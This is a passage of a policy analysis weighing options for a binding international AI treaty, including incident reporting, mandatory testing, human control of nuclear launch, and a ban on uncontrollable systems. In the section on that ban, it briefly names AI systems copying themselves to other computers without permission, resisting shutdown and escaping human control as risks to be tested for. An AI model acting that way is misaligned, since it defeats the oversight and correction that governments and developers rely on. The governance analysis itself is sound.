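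Incident reporting has the most visible support. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid and accurate reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Guterres wanted states to share information about near misses as well. Poorer countries would probably vote yes, since they would receive warnings about systems they cannot inspect and the rule would put little burden on them.

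The United States would probably object to reporting to a UN body. Other governments might hesitate to reveal a software flaw that their own intelligence services use. A duty to report "within days" could easily become a duty to share "timely information", the phrase in the Paris Call, and armed forces would probably win an exemption. States made a similar exemption in the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which they adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It requires reports about civilian reactors but leaves reports about nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

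The Scientific Panel already assesses risks for all governments, but no state has to give it information. A binding commitment to shared assessment would add that duty. The Panel has broad political support. When the Assembly appointed its members, Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. In the same debate, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", so China might ask for technical help in return for its vote.

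States would probably limit the duty to "non-sensitive findings", as the Paris signatories did. The commitment would then pass with a large majority, but if each government decides what is sensitive, the Panel could end up receiving only results that developers were willing to publish anyway.

Mandatory testing before release would impose a direct cost on developers. The United States would almost certainly refuse it at the UN under its current policy, and China would probably resist outside testers. Developing countries might split. They could benefit from tests they cannot run themselves, but Chatham House observes that many of them prioritize access to AI over regulation, and they may fear that testing would delay or restrict that access. The sponsors could probably open talks, but winning two-thirds of the vote for a strict text would depend on what they offered these countries.

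The easiest compromise would let each government set the standard and each developer choose the tester. The Paris signatories already refer to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Most authorities would also struggle to do the testing themselves. According to Chatham House, regulators depend largely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. Britain launched its AI safety institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, less than major private labs spend in a week.

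Testing before release also misses some of the danger. Burnham worries most that AI systems may soon develop their successors with little human involvement, and a company can use a model for this without releasing it. A stricter rule would require tests before internal use as well, but outsiders would find it much harder to check compliance because they may not know the model exists.

The General Assembly has already passed a non-binding resolution on human control of nuclear launch, by 118 votes to 9. Unlike the others, this rule would apply to simple software as well as frontier AI, so it is not strictly a frontier-risk commitment. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, but three of those six, the United States, Britain and France, have endorsed the principle elsewhere. A text limited to the launch decision might therefore win over states that rejected a rule on whole command systems.

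In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that the principle is necessary but insufficient. Governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other accountable. An officer may formally decide to launch but rely on an AI system's warning of an attack and its list of possible responses, with only minutes to question either. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal and ideally binding commitment, with regular reports and independent audits. Those states would probably accept the principle long before they accepted the audits.

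A ban on uncontrollable systems would address the most severe risk, and many governments could support it in general terms. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, considers the lack of red lines on such systems the main gap in global AI governance. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

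It is hard to decide which systems the ban would cover. In November, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (reported in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A strict reading of the ban could therefore include frontier models that companies already sell, while a loose reading would include only systems that a developer admits it cannot control, which no developer is likely to do. Negotiators would probably settle on a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and leave each government to decide what is appropriate.

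Drafters could reduce this problem by banning AI systems with specific abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers without permission or resisting shutdown in an agreed test. Governments would still have to agree on the test and let someone run it during development, so the ban would face the same difficulty as mandatory testing, which also requires access to systems in development.

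Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested at the same meeting that states begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be relatively easy to adopt because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing these weapons by any method. For the same reason, it would add little unless it also required developers to test their models or prevent them from giving dangerous help.

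### A universal treaty, a smaller agreement or no treaty yet

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian research centre CIGI, argues for a universal convention. States would first adopt shared objectives and a decision-making process, then add protocols on urgent subjects, including public safety and security. They could agree on the general convention before settling every technical standard.

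Wide membership would give developers fewer places to go to escape the rules. It would become more important as the technology spreads, since a treaty limited to today's leading countries might soon miss important developers. It would also give a say to governments that other AI initiatives have left out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

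But a universal process could spend years on principles and never reach the protocols. Chesterman recalls that when states discussed new AI institutions at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, they had little interest in anything ambitious and very little money for it. Supporters can answer that the convention could assign strict duties only to states with frontier developers and let two-thirds of the parties adopt protocols. This would help with reluctant states that have no frontier developers, but it would not get the United States to join.

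A smaller agreement could include only the states that matter most. Even modest rules between the United States and China could cover more of the risk than a strict treaty that neither joined. Two governments can discuss sensitive inspections in private and exchange concessions directly. Each can also respond if the other cheats, whereas a response is harder to organise among 193 states.

Negotiating outside the UN does not remove the veto, however. When states draft a treaty outside an international conference, Article 9 requires the consent of all of them. In a negotiation between two countries, the less willing one determines how strict the treaty can be, and both of these countries currently have strong reasons to keep it weak. A smaller forum could help if the United States objects mainly to the UN, but it will not be enough if the United States objects to any limit that might slow its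 companies.

A two-country agreement could also serve its members at other countries' expense. The leading states might agree to restrict access to powerful models while continuing to develop them. Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of the three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Other governments would have more reason to accept the agreement if it required the two countries to share safety findings and let others join on fair terms.

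Countries without leading developers can also set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Macron proposed making market access depend on the Paris principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a buyer's ability to cut off an AI system in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale". If enough countries adopted the same test, American developers would have to pass it to sell there, even if the United States never joined.

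That could give a treaty much more influence than the computing-power figures suggest. But it would not cover models that companies keep for internal use, and a small country acting alone might lose access before a large developer changed its product. The European Union and other large markets would have more leverage, but they also depend on American technology and could face trade retaliation.

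The case for waiting starts from these political limits. Chatham House considers cooperation nearly impossible under current conditions and expects a durable system only after a crisis makes inaction worse than agreement. Chesterman also argues that major international institutions have usually followed disasters, although he treats the ozone agreement as an exception. If a treaty is unlikely to work now, drafting one could take time from officials who might make more progress on national laws.

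Governments also have a technical reason to wait, because they do not yet have reliable tests for control and a treaty might require methods that soon prove useless. Chatham House adds that states cannot enforce an agreement if they dispute the basic facts. A weak treaty could also make voters and ministers believe that the problem is under control.

But waiting for a crisis assumes that people will be able to recover from it, which may be false if a system escapes human control or someone makes a pathogen with AI help. Uncertainty about tests is also a better argument against fixed tests than against all binding rules, because a treaty's parties can update its technical details, as they did with the ozone rules. Part of Chatham House's reasoning, that AI is a peripheral concern to decision-makers, is becoming outdated, since most delegations raised AI in the Assembly's 2026 general debate.

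The agreement on nuclear accidents suggests that it helps to prepare before a crisis. Governments adopted it quickly because of Chernobyl, but its drafters could build on reporting guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. States that cannot yet agree on an AI treaty could do similar work by defining a serious incident, choosing who should receive reports and testing a secure channel for them.

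Sponsors could seek a universal agreement for some commitments and smaller agreements for others. Incident reporting suits a universal agreement because an escaped system could cause harm in any country, and most governments would have to give up very little. Testing and limits on development depend more on the few states that host frontier developers, and those states would have to trust each other with sensitive information. A rule on nuclear launch mainly needs the support of the nine nuclear-armed states. If sponsors put all of these into one treaty, a state that opposed inspections could also hold up incident reporting, unless the mandate let negotiators adopt each part separately.
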